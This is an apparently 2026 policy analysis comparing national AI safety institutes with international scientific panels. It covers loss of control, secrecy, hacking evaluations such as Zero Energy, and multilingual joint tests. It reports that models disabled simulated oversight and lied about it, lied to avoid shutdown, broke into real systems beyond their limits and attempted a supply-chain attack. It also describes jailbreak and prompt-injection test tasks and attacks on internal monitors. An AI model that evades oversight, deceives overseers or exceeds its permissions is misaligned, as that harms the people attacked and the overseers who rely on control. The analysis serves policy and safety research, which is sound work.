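The second claim is less well supported. The Panel's executive summary says that AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. The body of the report says that these laboratories produced more than ten times as much data, and cites a 2025 study in *Nature Chemical Engineering*. Ten times the data need not mean ten times the discoveries, because most of the extra measurements may be of useless materials. The study's title also refers to "flow-driven data intensification", which suggests that much of the gain came from how the laboratory ran its experiments rather than from AI agents.

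The summary also misstates a finding about jobs. According to the body of the report, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes "about 60%" to "over 60%" and 1940 to 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States.

These look like mistakes made in a hurry, and none overturns a main finding. But many officials will read only the summary. The United Nations offers the summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French, so officials who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish cannot check one against the other.

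### The evidence dilemma

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while good evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but if it waits for proof, the damage may already have happened.

Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because scientists don't yet understand AI models well enough to predict their behaviour, and because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Competition makes the dilemma worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

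Research on biological weapons shows how this works. Early uplift studies found that AI gave people little or no help with related tasks, but the studies were small and newer models soon made them out of date. A later study found that models without safeguards helped substantially, but it came from a developer, Anthropic, and still needs to be confirmed by larger studies. Without waiting for firmer evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

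A synthesis can make this kind of decision easier. It can keep governments from waiting for evidence that already exists and show researchers which studies are missing. It can also help officials plan for several futures. The Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to much faster progress, and a government could decide now what it would do in each.

A panel cannot supply missing studies or say how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion a year and would prevent an accident costing £200 billion. On cost alone, the measure is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 0.5% a year. If the studies are compatible with anything from 0.1% to 3%, a panel can report that range, but ministers still have to decide whether to adopt the measure.

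Writing a synthesis also adds to the delay. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks. Less than six months later, Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step attack, in one of its attempts. The Safety Report's team tries to keep up by publishing shorter papers between editions. It issued two in 2025. The second, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November (Australian Government, *Second key update*, 2025). The UN Panel plans to use its thematic briefs in the same way.

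The UN Panel cites the Safety Report as its source for the dilemma between acting too soon and waiting too long, so the two panels did not identify it independently. The UN Panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting, while the Safety Report gives the two dangers about equal space.

### How each report describes loss of control

The two reports differ most clearly in tone on whether people might lose control of AI. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They say this requires that the systems can undermine control, that they tend to use that ability, and that people deploy them where they have the opportunity.

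Bengio and colleagues word their findings on loss of control cautiously. They write that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant ones. In experiments, models have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about doing so, but researchers had told them to reach their goal "at all costs". Some experts think human extinction is plausible. Others think AI will never have the required abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the likelihood is uncertain and the harm could be extreme.

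The UN Panel is blunter. It writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage this risk. It says there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and reports that such violations are already happening. It warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophe.

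The Panel does not support its stronger wording with newer evidence. It cites a 2024 survey for its statement that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, and a 2015 paper for the lack of reliable methods of control. The Panel does not define loss of control or mention the experts who find it implausible, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus.

The sentence about guarantees is also easy to misread. It is true, and it matters because engineers in industries such as aviation can often show that a system meets a numerical safety standard, while AI developers can't. But a government can't tell from the lack of a guarantee how likely a disaster is. Neither report gives a probability, and the Safety Report does not say how many experts hold each view.

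In the United Nations (2026) press release for the launch, co-chair Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, which is close to the report's findings. Ressa, the other co-chair, said that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high". The Panel's report contains no such judgement, so a government that quotes her should not attribute her view to all 40 members.

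The Safety Report is the better guide for a government choosing a policy on this question, because it shows what would have to be true for control to be lost. But the UN Panel was right to stress that models already break instructions. In the break-ins that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026, AI agents went beyond their limits outside a laboratory exercise, although these incidents fall well short of what Bengio's team means by loss of control.

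### Does the report hide the people responsible?

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI. The Panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and says that modern ones learn from experience in the form of data. The definition does not mention people, and Salvaggio argues that governments which adopt it will focus on what a system does and forget to ask who built it that way.

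Salvaggio compares the UN Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD's definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea of design in 2024, but the UN Panel left it out again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio partly blames Bengio, saying that his warnings about AI acting in unexpected ways draw attention to the machine and suit the industry.

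The Panel has not publicly answered Salvaggio directly, but its report contains much of an answer, and a government that read all of it could easily tell whom to hold responsible. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that names "design and deployment decisions" as the main causes of harm. Elsewhere, the United Nations report says that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". It also calls for legal incentives to make companies build safer systems.

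Salvaggio is right about the definition, though, and the Panel leaves out human developers elsewhere too. It writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning excessive flattery, to prolong conversations, but doesn't mention the companies that trained them. His account of the cause is weaker. The OECD removed "human-defined" nearly two years before the General Assembly created the Panel, and the EU's wording moved back towards human designers, so Bengio could not have led a steady drift. The Panel could meet most of the objection by adding that people design, train and deploy these systems.

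### Consensus and breadth

A report that 40 people must broadly agree on may say very little. The Panel's report shows signs of this. A section on elections describes fake recordings of a head of state's voice and a platform that allegedly favoured one candidate, but names neither the politician nor the platform. It mentions Romania, whose constitutional court annulled an election, only in a footnote. The Panel also suggests a "balanced approach" to regulation that combines binding laws with voluntary measures, which hardly any government would dispute.

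Consensus did not weaken the passages on loss of control, which are stronger than those in a report where Bengio had the last word. Since members need not endorse every point, a single objector may not have been able to block a finding. Agreement among people from 37 countries also makes the findings harder to dismiss as one country's opinion. Chinese, Russian and American experts, for example, all put their names to a report that plainly says AI developers design most of their own safety tests. The more serious problem is that readers can't see the disagreements. Footnotes recording dissent, like those the Safety Report allows, would let the majority write more sharply without pretending that everyone agreed.

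The Panel's broad task is a harder problem. Its report lists 386 references for seven domains. The Safety Report, on a much narrower subject, has 1,451 references and 220 pages, according to BISI. Bengio's team could give seven pages to biological and chemical risks, including how researchers test for them and why the results conflict. The UN Panel covers them in a few sentences, partly because it may not cover military subjects.

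The Panel's members don't need to be specialists in everything to write a synthesis, because they can draw on reviews written by specialists. The Panel also calls its report preliminary and says it does not try to cover every opportunity and risk, which is a fair answer to complaints about missing subjects. But this does not excuse the mistakes in the summary, which a few more weeks and a handful of outside readers would probably have caught. Short briefs on single subjects should suit 40 part-time experts better, provided that specialists review each one before publication.

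## Who learns what each body knows, and how soon?

Anyone can look up the studies a panel cites. Much of what a national institute learns stays with its own staff, the developer and a few officials, and other people learn only what the institute decides to publish.

UK AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023 but did not publish an analysis of the overall trends until its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. During those two years, British ministers could ask the institute how fast the models were improving, while other governments had to work it out from whatever results it released for individual models.

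### Where the information goes

Developers show UK AISI early copies of their models, and the institute has also attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to catch their own models misbehaving. It published some early lessons from that work in July 2026. Without such tests, outsiders have to rely on a company's own account of how well it supervises its systems.

Developers have more freedom to keep quiet about accidents. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the House of Commons science committee had to write to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements existed. In the letter of 4 September 2026, available from UK Parliament, the chair also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan promised his amendments on incident reporting a month later.

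The table shows where information goes after it reaches UK AISI or one of the panels.

| Audience | From UK AISI | From the two panels |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Results for their own models, sometimes before release | Drafts of the Safety Report, for companies that review it |
| Ministers | Private briefings | The published reports; governments that nominate advisers also see Safety Report drafts |
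| Intelligence agencies | Joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre | The published reports |
| Allied institutes | Joint tests or shared research, depending on the agreement | The published reports |
| Everyone else | The results that the institute chooses to publish | The published reports and their references |

UK AISI shares more with some allies than with others. Its 2024 agreement with its American counterpart provided for joint tests, staff exchanges, and shared research and model access. Its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers research findings and good practice in evaluation. Australia could therefore learn what UK AISI concluded about a model without getting to test it.

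Britain's own intelligence services are closer still. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber-attacks, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC helps UK AISI design its hacking tests, so it probably learns the results early. GCHQ also hacks into other countries' networks, so if a model discovers a new method of attack in a test, GCHQ might want to use it as well as defend against it. Outsiders have no way of finding out whether GCHQ uses such methods.

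Members of Parliament can wait a long time to meet the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting in July. After almost two months without confirmation, it wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September, asking him to arrange the meeting urgently.

### Why secrecy helps an institute, and what it costs

An institute that relies on voluntary access has to be good at keeping secrets. A version of a model without its safeguards would be valuable to criminals and competitors, and no developer would lend one to a body that might let it leak. Developers also worry about bad publicity, and would probably send fewer models if every unflattering result reached the press immediately.

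Secrecy can protect the public too. Suppose UK AISI finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to attack a water company. If the institute publishes the prompt immediately, anybody can use it until the developer fixes the model. If it tells the developer first and publishes after the fix, readers still learn that the safeguard failed. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way, and in 2025 the institute worked with the NCSC on how far the same practice could apply to AI safeguards.

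The law allows much of this confidentiality. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers government departments, but it exempts information supplied in confidence and information whose release would harm commercial interests or national security. American law has a similar exemption for confidential commercial information. Either institute would very likely refuse a journalist who asked for its full results on an unreleased model.

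Outsiders cannot check an institute's tests of an unreleased closed model, because only the developer can supply the model. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat at least the public tests that CAISI ran on it. Outsiders also can't see the results that an institute withholds. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but its news list on NIST's website mentions only a handful. If the published evaluations were the most alarming ones, or the least, readers would get the wrong idea of the rest.

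An institute may not even be able to tell people which models it hasn't seen. The British public learned from the Financial Times in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, and the opposition politician Ed Davey then raised the matter with Burnham in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Private evaluators have similar trouble. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the Prime Minister's appearance before a parliamentary committee, records Byrne's complaint as an MP that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of the redactions may have been reasonable, but a reader who sees only the redacted version can't judge.

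UK AISI has been more open about its own mistakes than it had to be. During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents under its supervision took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this itself, and in October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. Since the institute published something so embarrassing, it is probably not hiding every result that reflects badly on it, but this is weak evidence of how it handles results that reflect badly on a developer.

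### AI-enabled hacking in 2026

Hacking is a good case for comparing institutes and panels, because UK AISI published results throughout 2026 and both panels reported on AI's risks that year.

In April, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a small company network. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress near that limit, so AISI thought it would have done better with more tokens.

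The network was an easy target, with no active defences. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test didn't properly measure what it could do with the industrial equipment. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

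OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish "The Last Ones" (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). UK AISI published that result on 30 April, Digital Today reported. On the institute's hardest hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Earlier in April, the institute had scored Mythos Preview at 73% on expert-level puzzles. The change could reflect different puzzles or different runs, which is hard to tell without seeing the puzzles.

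The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. Unlike "The Last Ones", it had no deliberate way through, so a model had to find weaknesses that the designers had not intended.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. The results, with times and costs from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, were:

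| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer Astra model cost about 61% less and took about 64% less time. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost around $50. Both models formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen any model do this in its earlier simulations. De Zoete wrote that he had expected the test to last much longer.

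GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because it leaves out runs that did not finish, and the model may have been doing badly in those.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests, so a member of the public could not expect the same results. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the network was still difficult, but the success rate might have been lower without the mistake.

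A private evaluator also found a large improvement, though a less complete one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any task in the top category. The two sets of tests are strong evidence that hacking ability jumped between the two models, but they don't show that GPT-6 Astra can get into every system.

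Before the release, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety rules. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. OpenAI gave Astra that rating at launch, and UK AISI said that its results supported the rating for both models. This is the best case for voluntary testing, since a public body used a test it had built itself and supported a developer's alarming claim about its own product.

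Evidence of harm outside the laboratory has come more slowly. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. Martin wrote that, as of September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

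That may well be a sharp rise, but Burnham gave the comparison without the totals. Seven reports after a total of six would fit his words as well as 700 after 600. Victims and investigators may also have become better at noticing AI's role in attacks. The NCSC could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing monthly counts, which would reveal very little to attackers.

### What the panels had said, and when

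The Safety Report came out in February, two months before the Mythos Preview result. It said that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using general-purpose AI, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. Its finding that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks was fair for late 2025 but out of date by the end of April, after the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

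The institute's own estimates were changing just as fast. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the older rate (2^(12/8)) and about 5.9 at the newer one (2^(12/4.7)). Writers who stopped collecting evidence before December 2025 could have known only the slower rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the revised trend.

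The UN Panel had more recent evidence when it published its report on 1 July. Its central warning about safeguards fits what UK AISI found before and after that date. The warning is too general for a cyber agency to learn from it which kinds of network are now at risk or how cheaply somebody could attack them. But the Panel gave it five months before the Zero Energy results, and without access to any unreleased model.

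The table gives the time between a model's release and the first published finding. The panels don't report on single models, so for them it gives the shortest lag their timetables allowed.

| Finding | Model released | Finding published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | By 16 April | 9 days or less |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | April | 30 April | Less than a month |
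| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | 22 days |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 7 days |
| UK AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | About 18 November | 1 December | About 13 days |
| Safety Report on any model | Before December 2025 | 3 February 2026 | At least 65 days |
| UN Panel on Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | 1 July, at the earliest | At least 85 days |

UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview is undated, but techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) described the finding as early as 16 April.

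The institutes were faster in every case, usually by months, but they are not always fast. UK AISI published a different test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, so its Zero Energy result for that model came at least nine weeks after the institute first had access. The network took a long time to build and may not have been ready.

People inside the government can also learn a result before the public does. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about five days before the launch, and the public learned the result about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI could consider the finding when deciding whether to release the model, and ministers may have been able to see it too, but customers and other governments had to wait until it was public. A finding published two weeks after a launch is not much better than one published after two months for deciding whether the release is wise, but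 it is far more useful to people who defend networks.

### Did CAISSI stop publishing?

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also says Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

Taken literally, the claim is too broad. NIST's website lists these publications from the second half of 2026:

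- an assessment of GLM-5.2 (8 July)
- a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI (23 July)
- an assessment of GLM-5.3 (September)
- practices for handling incidents during training and testing (October)
- draft guidance on uplift studies (24 November, after the story appeared)

All three models on that list are Chinese, as are the DeepSeek models CAISI assessed earlier. The center's last full reports on unreleased American models seem to be the two it wrote with UK AISI at the end of 2024, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. It still tests American models, and its reports on Chinese models include some of the American scores for comparison. The July report on GLM-5.2, for example, shows how well Mythos Preview did at building attacks on Chrome. But these reports don't show how well the American models' own safeguards hold.

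So CAISI still publishes guidance, as well as assessments of Chinese models, but has stopped publishing separate assessments of American ones. The change began well before August, so members of Congress may also have had other missing reports in mind.

The government has not explained why, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. One possible reason is a lack of money and staff. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and has lost staff. Its director was out within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now standing in. But a staff shortage would presumably have reduced the assessments of Chinese models as well, and those continued.

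The rules on access explain more of the pattern on NIST's website. CAISSI can freely publish tests of open-weight Chinese models, but its agreements with American developers never included a promise to publish, and since June other agencies have been in charge of the classified tests of hacking ability. These arrangements would produce roughly the same pattern even if nobody had ordered the center to keep quiet.

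Some critics suspect political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear this could lead the center to soften its findings to suit the industry. If the request was recent, it can't explain a silence that Congress had noticed by August, but it could easily prolong that silence.

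Outsiders also can't see the rules under which the government tests American models before release. CBS News reported in September on the administration's testing framework, which was still unpublished. ARI and other organisations asked Trump to release it that same month. Without it, customers can't interpret a company's claim to have been through government testing, because they don't know what the test involved or what would have counted as failing.

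### UK AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

Britain's government has recently been much more open about its institute's advice. On Sunday 29 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter, and the institute posted it on its website the next day.

The directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, but that it might even lead to AI that builds more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Their main conclusion, which they introduced with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", was that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

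They were more definite about today's methods of keeping AI safe. They wrote that the methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows the methods will be good enough for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes this passage, which Burnham did not read to the committee in the part of the session that Byrne published.

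The same newspaper, using a Reuters report, attributes to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those are Burnham's own words, added after he finished quoting. The mistake makes the institute sound surer than it was. Someone who read only the news story might think British government scientists had measured progress towards self-improving AI, when the directors had said they did not know whether it would happen.

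The letter became public quickly, almost certainly by design. On the Monday, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that the letter had come the day before. He read out two passages and promised to publish it that afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office issued a statement at 15:14 and the letter ten minutes later. Burnham followed up with the committee in writing that evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

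Burnham told the MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. He had also talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. A warning from the institute's directors suited a prime minister who wanted to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. The directors probably knew when they wrote the letter that he would publish it.

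This doesn't make the advice less sincere, and there are good reasons to let the public read what scientists tell ministers. But no rule required Burnham to publish it. A prime minister who wanted to play down the same warning could have kept it private, and MPs might never have known it existed. One published letter is therefore weak evidence about what else the institute has told ministers.

The public also has much better evidence for some of the letter's concerns than for others. The Zero Energy results came out two days after the letter's date, with a technical report that experts can examine. The companies hold most of the evidence about how much AI speeds up AI development, and UK AISI may have seen some of it on condition that it kept the details confidential.

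### How findings reach the panels and other countries

A panel can use an institute's finding once the institute has published it. The UN Panel and Bengio's team then treat it like any other study.

The Safety Report has more direct access to UK AISI than the UN Panel does, because the institute provides most of the report's secretariat. Institute staff can point the writers to relevant results and explain how a test worked. They probably aren't free to share a developer's secrets, and a confidential result would be of limited use to the writers anyway, since readers could not look it up.

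Publication can be slow even when there is no obvious secret to protect. In July 2026, AISI used internal evaluations for its 2025 estimate of the gap between open and closed models. A panel that wanted the estimate for its next report might have had to wait until the gap had narrowed.

The Zero Energy finding is at the start of the same process. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the UN Panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, so the finding will be almost six months old before it reaches governments in that report. The United Nations has also promised briefs on fast-moving issues. One of these could reach governments sooner, and hacking seems an obvious subject.

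Countries without an institute can learn some things without the panels. A cyber agency in Bolivia could read about Zero Energy on 1 December, at the same time as everyone else outside the British government. It could also read the advice the NCSC published that day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In April, eight days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned British businesses in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI could now do work that once needed rare expertise, and their advice would have been just as useful to a bank in La Paz.

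Few small governments have staff who could make sense of the evidence on frontier AI. UK AISI, CAISI, Irregular and OpenAI use different tests and have different interests, and somebody has to decide whether 12 successes on a simulated network mean that a real ministry is in danger. An international panel does this for these governments, states how confident it is, and in the UN's case publishes the summary in six languages. For many officials, this will be the only assessment of the evidence they see that didn't come from a company or a foreign government.

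Neither panel can tell countries without an institute what institutes learn in private. Britain may learn of a model's dangerous ability before release, in time to warn its hospitals. In the US, trusted partners may also get the model itself early under Executive Order 14409. A country with no institute and no such arrangement learns of the ability when attackers do, and gets a panel's report some months later.

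## How does each form help governments act together?

Governments can cooperate on AI by agreeing on the facts, on how to test models, or on what to do. International panels mainly help them agree on the facts. A panel gives every government the same document to argue from, and because its writers come from many countries, no government has to rely on a rival's account. National institutes are better placed to agree on test methods, because they can run the same test, compare results and find out why the results differ.

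Governments themselves have to agree on what to do. If several countries want to warn each other when an AI agent breaks into someone's systems, a panel can report how often this has happened. Institutes can work out what should count as an incident and what evidence to keep, but only ministers can promise to send the warning.

### The International Network

The institutes' main forum is the International Network. TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when only a few countries had institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement behind the Network, were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Silicon UK's *US To Host International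 Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was missing, although it had attended the Bletchley summit.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement, dated 21 November, describes its members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The members also issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

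The Network has published three joint tests. Britain and the US have also tested models as a pair, twice before a model's release.

| Date | Institutes | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, for the Network | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and 14 languages |
| November 2024 | UK and US | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pre-deployment evaluation |
| December 2024 | UK and US | OpenAI's o1 | Pre-deployment evaluation |
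| February 2025 | The Network, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The Network, led by Singapore and the UK | Two unnamed models in the fraud and data tests | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and hacking |
| July 2026 | UK and US | Kimi K3 | Hacking |

### Three teams, three answers

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first test to see whether three competent teams would get the same result. They deliberately chose well-known public tests that leading models had nearly mastered, and gave them to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta.

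National teams testing the same model on a set of school mathematics problems got different scores at first. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported 96.4% for the US team, 94.8% for the British team and 89.9% for the Singaporean team. The teams then shared their code and records, and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. Fixing those differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%, which lowered the model's implied error rate from one problem in ten to about one in 26.

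On a reading test, the US team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. Debugging could not remove the difference, because no team had made a mistake. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions it gave, so it measured what the model could do with much more help than the others provided. If a treaty had put extra duties on any model scoring above 80, this model would have been covered under the US result but not under the other two.

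Governments that want common rules therefore need to agree on the details of a test as well as its name. The pilot is good evidence for this because all the teams had the same model and questions and met every week.

### Languages and laws

The second exercise examined whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the two models in every language, and people who spoke each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

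One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, by no more than about 10–15%. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of them safely. But privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in some other languages, so a developer can't assume that a model is safest in English.

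The members also had an AI model judge the answers, since human judging is slow. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often misjudged answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Some differences between countries came from their laws. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was no longer wrong there. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. Institutes can agree on how to count such answers, but not on a single correct answer unless somebody decides whose law applies.

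In the third exercise, the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 fraud and data tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing an attacker's instructions.

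The agents passed only 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, far less than the chatbots did. But an agent could fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or using its tools wrongly, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in some such failure of execution. The models and tasks also differed from those in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues treat the comparison as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, which seems about right.

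Two members used the exercise to test their own changes. South Korea found that larger models generally passed more often and that adjusting the randomness of a model's answers made no significant difference. France rewrote the instructions for the AI judges. The two standard judges disagreed with people on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

### Who ran the tests

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published reports to see what each of the ten members had done. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or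 Canada running a model in any exercise.

Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise, its staff judged and analysed the answers in Swahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, which added risks that mattered to Kenyans. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own method. Nothing in the published record shows that Kenya's government could repeat the test on next year's models.

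Money can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich and was in much the same position. Adan and colleagues admit that the reports don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

The pilot was useful because three teams had worked separately and could then find their mistakes. It also showed how easily separate teams get different scores, which is an argument for letting one team run everything. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya did not control the judging tools, so the people most likely to notice a problem had little power to fix it.

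Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise by the Network after July 2025. The US had not taken part in that last one.

### A new name and a first guide

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the US had removed from its own institute's name six months earlier. The omission probably made it easier for the US to stay. CAISI (2026) wrote in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network as well as for good measurement.

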